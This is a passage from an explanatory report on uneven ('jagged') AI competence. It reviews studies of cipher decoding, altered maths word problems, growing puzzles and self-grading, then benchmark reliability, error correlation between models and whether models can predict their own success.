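A second comparison used the same messages with different shifts. GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in online text. GPT-4's wrong answers could be fluent. Given a message with a shift of 12 that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

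McCoy and colleagues claim only that some versions of a task are harder for a model than others. They used simple prompts and expected better prompts to raise the scores, so the results don't show that GPT-4 was unable to decode the difficult messages.

Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test on a preview version of o1. Accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable. Unlike earlier models, o1 at first seemed to do about as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, which is a much rarer task.

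Those scores were too close to 100% to show a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the message was probable, but did better with 13 when the message was improbable. On some tasks where o1 was equally accurate on the common and rare versions, it wrote far more reasoning for the rare one.

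The evidence from newer models is less direct. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 a message made of random nonsense words. The model decoded it, though its output repeatedly questioned the answer because it made no sense in English, but failed to encode the same kind of text. This result comes from a single query. *CipherBank* (2025) reports frequent errors on people's names in two of its ciphers. This fits the theory, since names are hard to guess from context, but the benchmark has no matched set of probable messages.

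The probability of a message matters little in practice when a model can decode a cipher by writing and running a short program, because the program will decode improbable messages as reliably as probable ones. Probability matters more in work that no simple program can do, such as copying an unusual clause from an otherwise standard contract.

### School mathematics with new names, numbers and clauses

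GSM8K is a public collection of school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its questions may have been in models' training data. To test for this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers in 50 different ways. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

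Most models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical new set. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching problems to solution steps seen in training rather than reasoning formally.

GSM-Symbolic also emphasizes the spread in scores across its 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If a model had an 80% chance of solving every question, its score on a set would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points through chance alone. We would expect a narrower spread if the model nearly always solves some questions and nearly always fails others.

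The fall in the average is a better test. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-examined it in 20 of the same models. Its analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty, because 50 versions of one question aren't 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. Allowing for the larger numbers removed the significance in half of the eight cases. The remaining causes differed from model to model:

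- Phi-2 kept its deficit when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt, but lost it when it wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to a computer. Its weakness was probably in calculation.
- Gemma-2b lost its deficit when the worked examples first listed the given quantities. It may have had trouble remembering which number belonged to which object.
- For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

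There may still be a small effect despite the non-significant result, since 100 original questions are too few to reveal one. All 20 models also had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately left out newer models. Their analysis weakens the general claim about language models in 2024 but provides little evidence about the best models of 2026.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the problems. For example, they added a second price change and then a discount to a question about the cost of a phone call. Accuracy fell with each addition. But each new clause also required more calculation, so this experiment measures the effect of difficulty and doesn't isolate a change that leaves the problem equally hard.

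The experiment with irrelevant clauses has held up better. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted five and answered 185. Accuracy fell in every model tested, by more than 65% in Phi-3-mini and also significantly in o1-preview. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause generally did not restore their accuracy.

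School problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues judged the models against what they would expect of a pupil who understood the mathematics, but didn't measure how often real pupils make the mistake. Their results therefore show that models are easily distracted, but don't show that people are less easily distracted.

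Re-tests have found the same weakness in later models. The original clauses were never released, so Qu and Gomes (2026) wrote their own for *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* and reproduced the failure in Llama-3.3-70B. To separate the effect of distraction from that of length, they wrote control problems with neutral clauses that had the same length and contained the same numbers. They traced the failure to the stage where the model chooses its operations, which fits the needless subtraction in the kiwi problem.

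*BanglaMATH* (2025) added up to four irrelevant facts to school math problems in Bangla. When two facts were added, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy. Both were capable general models, though not the strongest of 2026, and some of the loss may be specific to Bangla.

### Puzzles that grow longer

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple varied the size of puzzles while keeping their rules the same. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

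"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles of increasing size. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model failed every time. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they were still below their output limit. They failed on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles even when they were given the correct algorithm.

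Lawsen soon objected, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), that the test caused part of the collapse. In a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, the larger versions had no solution with the boat provided, yet the scoring counted models' attempts as failures. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions also exceeded what a model could output. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves, they succeeded with 15 disks. This request is easier in one respect because programs for this puzzle are common in textbooks and online.

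*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the river-crossing and Tower of Hanoi tests. When the river puzzle included only solvable versions, models solved it with more than 100 pairs of people, so the original collapse on that puzzle came from including unsolvable versions. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, which fit easily within the output limit, so the limit can't fully explain the failures.

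A model's success rate can collapse without any sudden loss of skill because small errors accumulate. If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, its errors are independent, and one wrong move ruins the solution, then its chance of success falls as the number of moves grows.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
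| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

If a test used only 5-disk and 15-disk puzzles, the model's success rate would be close to 1 on the shorter puzzles and close to 0 on the longer ones, even if its skill at each move was the same. The two peaks would come from the tester's choice of lengths.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) split a 20-disk puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and gave each move to separate calls to a small language model, along with the rule and the current position. The calls voted on every move, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. The language model could clearly apply the rule. The Apple experiment still shows that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't carry out long procedures reliably by themselves. It also shows that more reasoning helped only up to a point, but not that the models' reasoning was an illusion.

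### Directions when streets are closed

A model can also perform almost perfectly on ordinary cases because those cases never test what it has failed to learn. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. Given a start and a destination, the models nearly always produced a valid route.

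The researchers then forced detours, as if a few streets had closed. Detours at about 1% of turns cut one network's success from nearly every trip to about two thirds of trips. The destination was still reachable, so a driver with an accurate map would have taken another route. The map that the researchers reconstructed from a network's directions contained streets that didn't exist and couldn't have been built.

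Networks trained on random routes through the city handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, probably because the random routes included more of the possible turns. Although efficient routes were better examples of the task, they contained less information about the street layout. This supports the explanation based on gaps in the training data, but the gap did not show up on trips like those in the training data.

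*Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, applies the finding to even the best-performing large language models. That goes too far, because the networks in the street experiment were trained only on directions, whereas a commercial model has also been trained on text about maps and may be able to use one.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a network trained on the orbits of planets. The network predicted orbits well but failed to apply Newton's laws when adapted to related physics tasks. This extends the finding to a second subject. Both experiments used specially trained networks, however, and neither shows how a leading model of 2026 would plan a route around a closed street.

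### Producing an answer and judging one

People usually find it easier to judge a piece of work than to produce it. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), West, Lu and colleagues tested whether this holds for AI by keeping the subject matter the same and changing the task. Models such as GPT-4 often matched or outperformed people at producing text or images, but did worse than people at picking the right answer from several options or answering questions about their own output.

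In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap in nine reasoning models. A model that is good at mathematics can grade a solution by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the steps. To prevent this, the researchers made 1,001 flawed solutions with correct answers. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, replaced the argument with circular reasoning, or deleted a fact from the question so that the solution relied on something not given.

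The graders gave each solution 0 to 3 points, with 3 reserved for flawless work. A grade below 3 counted as spotting the flaw. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they often gave flawed solutions a 3.

| Grader | Flawed solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People | 74.5% |

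The models graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions in which both were wrong.

The 195 people in the study solved 80.8% of their problems, so their gap between solving and grading was about 6 points. They worked only on problems based on GSM8K, whereas the models also graded harder ones, so the table can't be used to rank people against models. Comparing solving with grading within each group is safer. People spent less time grading than solving, but the models wrote more reasoning to grade a flawed solution than to solve a problem.

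The clearest evidence about the cause comes from an experiment by Sun and colleagues, who took flawed solutions that four open models had judged correct and added one to the final answer, leaving the flawed steps unchanged. The models reversed their verdicts in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. In those cases, they had evidently missed the flaws because the final answer was correct.

Part of the gap may come from disagreement over standards. One solution about a 60-mile bicycle trip left out the subtraction that produced its answer. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but classed it as minor, on the assumption that the student had done the subtraction mentally. Many teachers might be equally lenient, and people were close to chance when judging solutions with missing steps. But the instructions said to penalise gaps in logic, and leniency can't explain why the same steps were judged unacceptable when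 only the final answer changed.

The newer models in the table do much better than o1, so the gap has narrowed, but it remains. The gap matters most when a company uses one model to check another's work. A checker that accepts any solution with a familiar answer will approve reasoning that fails on the next problem, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

### The same training with different random seeds

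The experiments described so far compare tasks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Networks of the same size, trained on the same data, could end up with very different abilities.

In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

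In another experiment, networks learned to turn English statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both a rule based on sentence structure, which is correct in English, and a rule based on word order. The test used sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule thoroughly. Increasing the size to six layers split the scores into two peaks, with most networks at 100% and some at 0% because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

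The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. They reset its final layers at random and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture:

- With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most of the models scored near zero.
- With 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.
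- Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

This split was mostly about answer format. The models near zero hadn't learned to respond with one of the options. The upper group had, and some of those models also recovered a little knowledge.

A pass-or-fail score can create two groups artificially. For example, a network can get 39 digits of a sum right and still receive no credit. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability the networks gave to the correct output, which varies continuously, and two groups still appeared. For the 10% mixture, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). But the distribution of loss on the training text had only one peak.

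These results show bimodality across many training runs on one task, whereas the claim about bimodal competence concerns one network on many tasks. The two could be linked. If training either succeeds or fails at each of many skills, a single finished model will have mastered some and missed others, and its success rates might cluster near 1 and 0. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, and large commercial models may behave differently from small or partly reset ones. Developers rarely train a large model more than once, so they can't easily find out whether it missed a skill by chance.

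### Limits of the design

An experiment that changes one feature can show that the feature affects performance, but not how often users will encounter it. Measuring that frequency requires a record of real requests. If an irrelevant clause lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points and 5% of an office's requests contain one, overall accuracy falls by only one point.

Testers also choose changes they expect to cause errors. McCoy and colleagues say they picked tasks on which the models would make errors, because they couldn't learn what makes a task harder from a model that always succeeds. This is a sound way to find causes, but the resulting failure rates overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

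Publishing the altered tasks creates another problem, because developers can train models on them. A model trained on thousands of problems with irrelevant remarks about the size of fruit might learn to ignore size. It would then solve the kiwi problem every time, but fail when a shop buys only large kiwis and the five small ones should be subtracted. It would score perfectly on the published test and still be unable to tell which facts matter. A better test would pair each irrelevant remark with a similar one that changes the answer.

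*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) made edits of this kind to stories about what people believe and want, such as changing "like" to "dislike", which reversed the correct answer. On the edited stories, models trained to imitate examples lost 17.1% and 14.1% of their accuracy in two comparisons, while models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.9% and 4.7%. Most of the remaining errors by the reinforcement learning models involved edits that had left the correct answer unclear.

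Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a changed rule. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes mathematics problems that state a new rule in place of a familiar one. Fine-tuned models often ignored the new rule and solved the familiar problem instead. To detect this failure, testers must keep making altered tasks that the developer hasn't seen. Templates like those in GSM-Symbolic help, because a program can fill them with new names and numbers for each test.

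## Benchmark results across many tasks

A benchmark tests a model on hundreds or thousands of items, so its results can show whether errors are spread across many items or concentrated in a few. Controlled experiments rarely show this, because their designers pick a few tasks where they expect models to have trouble. However, benchmark designers' choices also affect the scores.

### Humanity's First Exam

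Google's exam of easy questions, *Humanity's First Exam*, repeats each question and also tests close variants of it. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting mistakes that people shared on X and Reddit after new models came out. The mistakes fell into five areas: logical reasoning, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. In a trial set of 500 prompts, a single question often mixed several skills, so the researchers divided the five areas into 23 narrower ones. The final exam covers 20 of them.

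They then wrote new questions, called seeds. Each seed had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, and be solvable by ordinary people without special knowledge. A wrong answer had to look absurd coming from an advanced model. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. This screening took place in May and June 2026 and used two Gemini 3.1 models from Google, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. In all, 321 seeds passed.

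The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family consists of a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The prompts include images in 79 families and use only text in the other 57. Google keeps 432 prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

The screening strongly affects what the scores mean. The five models made a total of 20 attempts at each candidate seed, and a question stayed in if at least one attempt failed. A question that every model had a 99% chance of solving would stay in 18% of the time, and one that every model had an 80% chance of solving would stay in 99% of the time. The exam therefore favours questions that models found hard in mid-2026, though it also includes some that they rarely get wrong. Its scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, and a random sample of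 easy questions would almost certainly produce fewer errors.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first among the 18 models tested, wasn't on the screening panel, so the screening didn't target its mistakes. The questions it got wrong are probably ones that older models also found difficult.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters solved each seed in the final set, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher on single attempts. Raters may make mistakes through inattention, and their average doesn't show whether the same person would solve all four variants every time. The exam is good evidence that models fail on questions most people can answer, but it doesn't establish that people are more consistent than the best models.

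### Sixteen correct answers

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the main measure, family pass^4. Faisal explains that a model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each prompt correctly in all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

The leading models' errors must cluster in a minority of families. The measure requires 16 correct answers in a row, and a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would have only a 61% chance of achieving that. The leading models did far better. If the measure required only four correct answers, the same model would have an 89% chance, and the observed 85.8% would suggest that errors occur almost at random.

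| Pattern of errors at 97% accuracy | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| Errors independent across all attempts | 61% |
| Average of the five best models | 85.8% |
| Every family either all right or all wrong | 97% |

Errors cluster strongly within families. At 97% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.48 errors per family of 16 answers. If it fails 14.2% of families, each failed family contains about 3.4 errors. If errors were independent, it would fail 39% of families, with only about 1.2 errors in each. Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and scored 92.4% on family pass^4, which implies about 4.6 errors per failed family.

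At least two patterns of success rates would produce the five-model average:

- The model solves every prompt in about 15% of families only 79% of the time and never errs in the others.
- In about 14% of families, the model always solves three of the prompts but solves the fourth only about 15% of the time.

The second pattern is much closer to bimodal competence, since nearly every prompt has a success rate at or near 0% or 100%. Telling the patterns apart requires the success rate of each prompt. All five leading models scored 100% on family pass@4, meaning each solved every family at least once, but a model might still fail a particular prompt within a family almost every time.

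Kelly and colleagues plotted 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them had a family pass@4 of at least 98.5%, but family pass^4 ranged from 92.4% down to 18.6%, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 73.7%. The weaker models could evidently do most of these tasks some of the time, but not consistently.

Kelly and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in family pass^4 by repeatedly resampling whole families, because variants of one question aren't independent. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of roughly 2 points. A lead of one or two points may therefore be due to chance, but Astra's 12-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is probably real.

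Clustering also matters for long tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. With independent errors and 97% accuracy per step, failure becomes more likely than success once a task reaches 23 steps. If errors cluster, the model will succeed much more often than this calculation predicts on tasks made up of steps it handles well, and will regularly fail even short tasks that include a step it handles badly.

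### Mistakes in reading images

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Google's exam. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Only 58% of the prompts include an image, so models were about twice as likely to answer wrongly on prompts with an image as on text-only prompts.

The exam measures individual skills less reliably. Causal reasoning has two families, arithmetic three, and commonsense physics four, so a single family can change the score in these categories by 25 to 50 points. The category for following strict instructions, such as a ban on certain output, has 13 families, which is still few.

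Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before an answer helped far less on images than on text and symbolic tasks. One likely reason is that a model reasons from what it has already extracted from the image. If it hasn't extracted which mugs are steaming, more reasoning won't supply that information. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 could correct its letter counts by spelling out a word because it had already learned the spelling.

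A model might do better if it could look at an image again, for example by running code to enlarge part of it. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) allowed this on 161 questions about scientific images, with three runs per question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking again, but it does show that a long inspection doesn't mean the answer is correct.

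The same benchmark showed a gap between capability and reliability on much harder tasks than those involving mugs. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, answering 103 of the 161 questions (64%) correctly in all three runs. Models that solved similar numbers of questions at least once differed widely in how consistently they solved them.

Analogue clocks are a simple test of position and direction, since the reader has to tell two hands apart and judge their angles. In *ClockBench* (2025), Alek Safar tested 11 models and a group of people on 180 clocks. The people read 89.1% correctly, compared with 13.3% for the best model. When a model read the time correctly, it could usually add hours or convert the time to another zone, so the difficulty was in reading the dial. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* reported that the best model read about 50% correctly. That is still well below the human score,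 but such a large improvement in less than a year makes a permanent limit unlikely.

Image generators have had a similar profile. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) used an object detector to check whether images matched their prompts. SDXL, a leading open image generator at the time, drew a single requested object 98% of the time, the right number of objects 39% of the time, and two objects in the requested positions 15% of the time. In *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), GPT-4o scored 99%, 85% and 75% on the same three tests. The weakest skills had improved most, so the scores were closer together.

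*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), a paper by Google researchers, showed that one cause of garbled lettering in generated images was that many image generators received the prompt as tokens, which hid the spelling of its words. Spelling improved when the researchers used a text encoder that processed individual characters. In a diagram, each label must also sit beside the right part, so a check of spelling alone would pass a drawing of the heart with two correctly spelled labels swapped.

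### Accuracy on maintenance rules

A benchmark of industrial maintenance comes closest to a direct claim of bimodality. Engineers write rules to monitor equipment in buildings and factories. A rule might raise an alert when a machine's temperature stays above 80°F for two hours, and a technician then has to decide what to inspect. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turned 118 such rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions and tested 29 language models on them.

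A program lists the combinations of conditions that can trigger each rule. For a rule triggered by C together with either A or B, it lists A with C and B with C. It then pairs each combination with possible actions. Most questions ask for the most relevant action, with wrong options drawn from dissimilar rules. The remaining 22.6% ask which action doesn't belong.

The best model scored 73.6%. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of the questions, and leading models correctly answered 10 of the 12 questions that no practitioner got right. The benchmark therefore measures specialist knowledge. Unlike Google's exam, it can show that models fail at tasks people find easy only if practitioners handle well the rules that models get wrong.

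De Silva and colleagues call accuracy per rule bimodal. Their rules clearly differ in difficulty. The standard deviation of accuracy between rules is 0.222, but chance alone would produce only about 0.07 if all rules were equally hard. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of about √(0.222² − 0.07²), or 0.21, for the real differences between rules.

The evidence for two peaks is much weaker. Bimodal competence would put most rules at the extremes, but only about 19% are there, and about 31% are in the middle band. The standard deviation of 0.21 is also too small for a sharp split. It would be 0.5 if a model always succeeded on half the rules and always failed on the rest, and about 0.29 if accuracy were uniform between 0 and 1. A smooth curve with a single peak near 93% and an average of 70% can have a standard deviation of 0.21.

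The figures establish over-dispersion but not the shape of the distribution, which could have two milder peaks. For example, if a model's accuracy were 45% on half the rules and 85% on the rest, the standard deviation would be 0.20. That distribution would be bimodal in the statistical sense, but far from one in which the model almost always succeeds on some rules and almost never on others.

Accuracy per rule could also hide bimodality across single questions. Each rule has about 57 questions on average. A model with 50% accuracy on a rule might always answer half of its questions correctly and never the other half, or it might have a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Only repeated attempts at the same questions could distinguish these cases.

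The differences between rules also make the benchmark less precise than its size suggests. De Silva and colleagues calculate that the 6,690 questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. For a score of 73.6%, that raises the standard error from about 0.5 percentage points to nearly 4. The three best models were within one point of each other, so the benchmark cannot reliably rank them.

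Altered versions of the questions help show what the models rely on. When one version offered ten options instead of four, the leading model's score fell by 13.8 points. Some loss is inevitable because guesses are less likely to be right with more options. If the model knew about 65% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 74% with four options and 69% with ten. Guessing would then account for only about 5 points of the loss, so most of the rest probably came from wrong options that misled the model. Smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

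Rewriting the rules as ordinary prose, without changing their content, lowered the models' scores by an average of 4.2 points. The largest failure came when the researchers inverted the conditions so that the original answer became wrong. The leading model still chose that answer 63% of the time. If the mix of questions was similar, a model that ignored the conditions would have chosen it about 74% of the time, so inverting them made surprisingly little difference.

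De Silva and colleagues conclude that current models recognise rules as familiar templates and don't evaluate the conditions. Fine-tuned models made a similar mistake on a mathematics problem, solving the familiar version after the stated rule had changed. But in De Silva and colleagues' test, the models may have chosen the old answer because it still seemed the best one available. If the alternatives came from dissimilar rules, as in the main benchmark, the old answer may have been the only option that suited the equipment. Adding a "no action needed" option would distinguish between the two explanations.

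### The jaggedness index and its choices

Comparing how uneven models are requires a common scale for different tasks. Morris and colleagues define a jaggedness index as the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks, where each z-score measures the model's distance from the human average. Their worked example uses AIME, a school mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

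| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | 75% |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is half of 1.99 + 1.02, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro improved a little in mathematics and a great deal on the puzzles, which narrowed the distance and lowered the index to 0.91. An index of zero means only that a model's z-scores are equal, so a model that was two standard deviations below people on every task would score zero.

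Adding one task could reverse the result. If, hypothetically, both models also scored two standard deviations below people at reading clocks, the index would be 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model would then be slightly more jagged, because its progress elsewhere would have widened the gap between its clock-reading score and its other scores.

The choice of human baseline matters just as much. Morris and colleagues compare the mathematics scores with those of experts, but ordinary adults would do far worse on AIME. If ordinary adults averaged 1 point with a standard deviation of 1 (again, invented figures), both models would be more than ten standard deviations above them, and the cap of three would apply. The index would rise to about 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro, and further progress in mathematics could not change it.

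Tasks that nearly everyone can do have the opposite problem. If people average 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model that scores 89% is three standard deviations below the human average. That 6-point shortfall counts as much as a far larger one on a task where people's scores vary widely. This may be reasonable, since users are surprised when a model fails at something everyone can do, but it lets easy tasks dominate the index.

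Morris and colleagues discuss three ways to choose the tasks. A list based on human cognitive abilities has a manageable 10 to 20 categories but may miss skills that people lack. Practical skills such as coding or writing are easier for buyers to interpret, but there are hundreds of them and no agreed way to pick a few. A third list would be based on what people use AI for, which changes as the systems improve. Index values are therefore comparable only when they use the same tasks and baseline. The index also measures a model without tools, so it can include weaknesses that a calculator or a search engine would remove.

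### One general factor

Other research emphasises that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests. Researchers study this pattern with principal component analysis, a way to find a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models.

In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single weighted combination of standard benchmark scores explained about 80% of the variation in those scores between language models. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern in newer models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), where the main component reflected general capability. A second, smaller component distinguished models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude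 models.

These findings concern differences between models, so they don't contradict jaggedness, which is the variation in a single model's performance across tasks. The invented scores below show both kinds of difference.

| | Competition mathematics | Summarising contracts | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 70% | 5% |
| Medium model | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| Large model | 90% | 90% | 25% |
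| People | 10% | 80% | 90% |

The three models improve together on every task, so a single factor explains all the differences between them. Yet each is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at reading clocks. A general factor implies that models do relatively badly on the same tasks, but people may find those tasks easy.

The size of the general factor also depends on which models an analysis includes. Suppose that general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that strengths specific to one task add a standard deviation of 8. General ability then explains 400/(400 + 64), or 86%, of the variance on each task. Among leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 4 points. If task-specific strengths varied as much as before, general ability would explain just 16/(16 + 64), or 20%. An overall score is therefore much more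 useful for choosing between a small model and a large one than between two leading models.

Average scores also hide differences on single items, because a benchmark score combines hundreds of items and a model's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. Two models can both score 80% while failing different fifths of the test, and they would look identical in an analysis of total scores.

### Whether models fail on the same items

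The leading models have different strengths. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score on scientific images but led in only three of the eight domains that Artificial Analysis tested. On Google's exam, it had the lowest family pass^4 of the five best models. The two tests differ in more than their questions, since models could use tools on the scientific images, but a buyer who looked at only one would misjudge how Carbon compares with its rivals.

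*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Users who ask two models and check where they disagree will therefore catch fewer errors than they would if the models failed on different questions.

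Checking one model's answers against another's catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. As an example with invented error rates, suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and they would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If instead the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, they would give the same wrong answer on 3% of questions. Comparing their answers would still expose 70% of the first model's errors, but about nine times as many would go undetected as if the errors were independent.

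## Tests of whether models know when they are wrong

A user can look for likely errors without consulting a second model. They can ask a model how confident it is, ask it the same question several times and compare the answers, or allow it to say that it doesn't know. These checks need only the model's outputs, so they work even when a company keeps the network itself secret. (Researchers who have access to the network can also estimate confidence from its internal activity.)

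### Predicting success before a task

A prediction of success is most useful before the work starts, when a user can still give the task to someone else. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict their own success.

The first used 1,140 short Python programming tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers asked each model for the probability that it would succeed at a task, and separately had it attempt the task. They tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families with reasoning switched off, because a reasoning model could have solved the task in its hidden reasoning before predicting whether it would succeed.

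Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked tasks better than chance, giving higher probabilities of success to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at ranking, but Claude models seemed to improve at it as they became more capable, and their overconfidence fell steadily. Most Claude models still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models.

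Overconfidence is the easier of the two problems to correct. If a model's predictions are always 20 points too high, a user with a record of past results can subtract 20 points. But if a model gives the same probability to tasks it will solve and tasks it will fail, no such adjustment can distinguish them.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. The model could decline a contract at no cost or accept it, earning $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt so the model could learn from them. The researchers chose contracts so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. On average, a model would therefore break even by accepting everything or declining everything, and would earn 50 cents per contract offered if it accepted only those it could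 complete.

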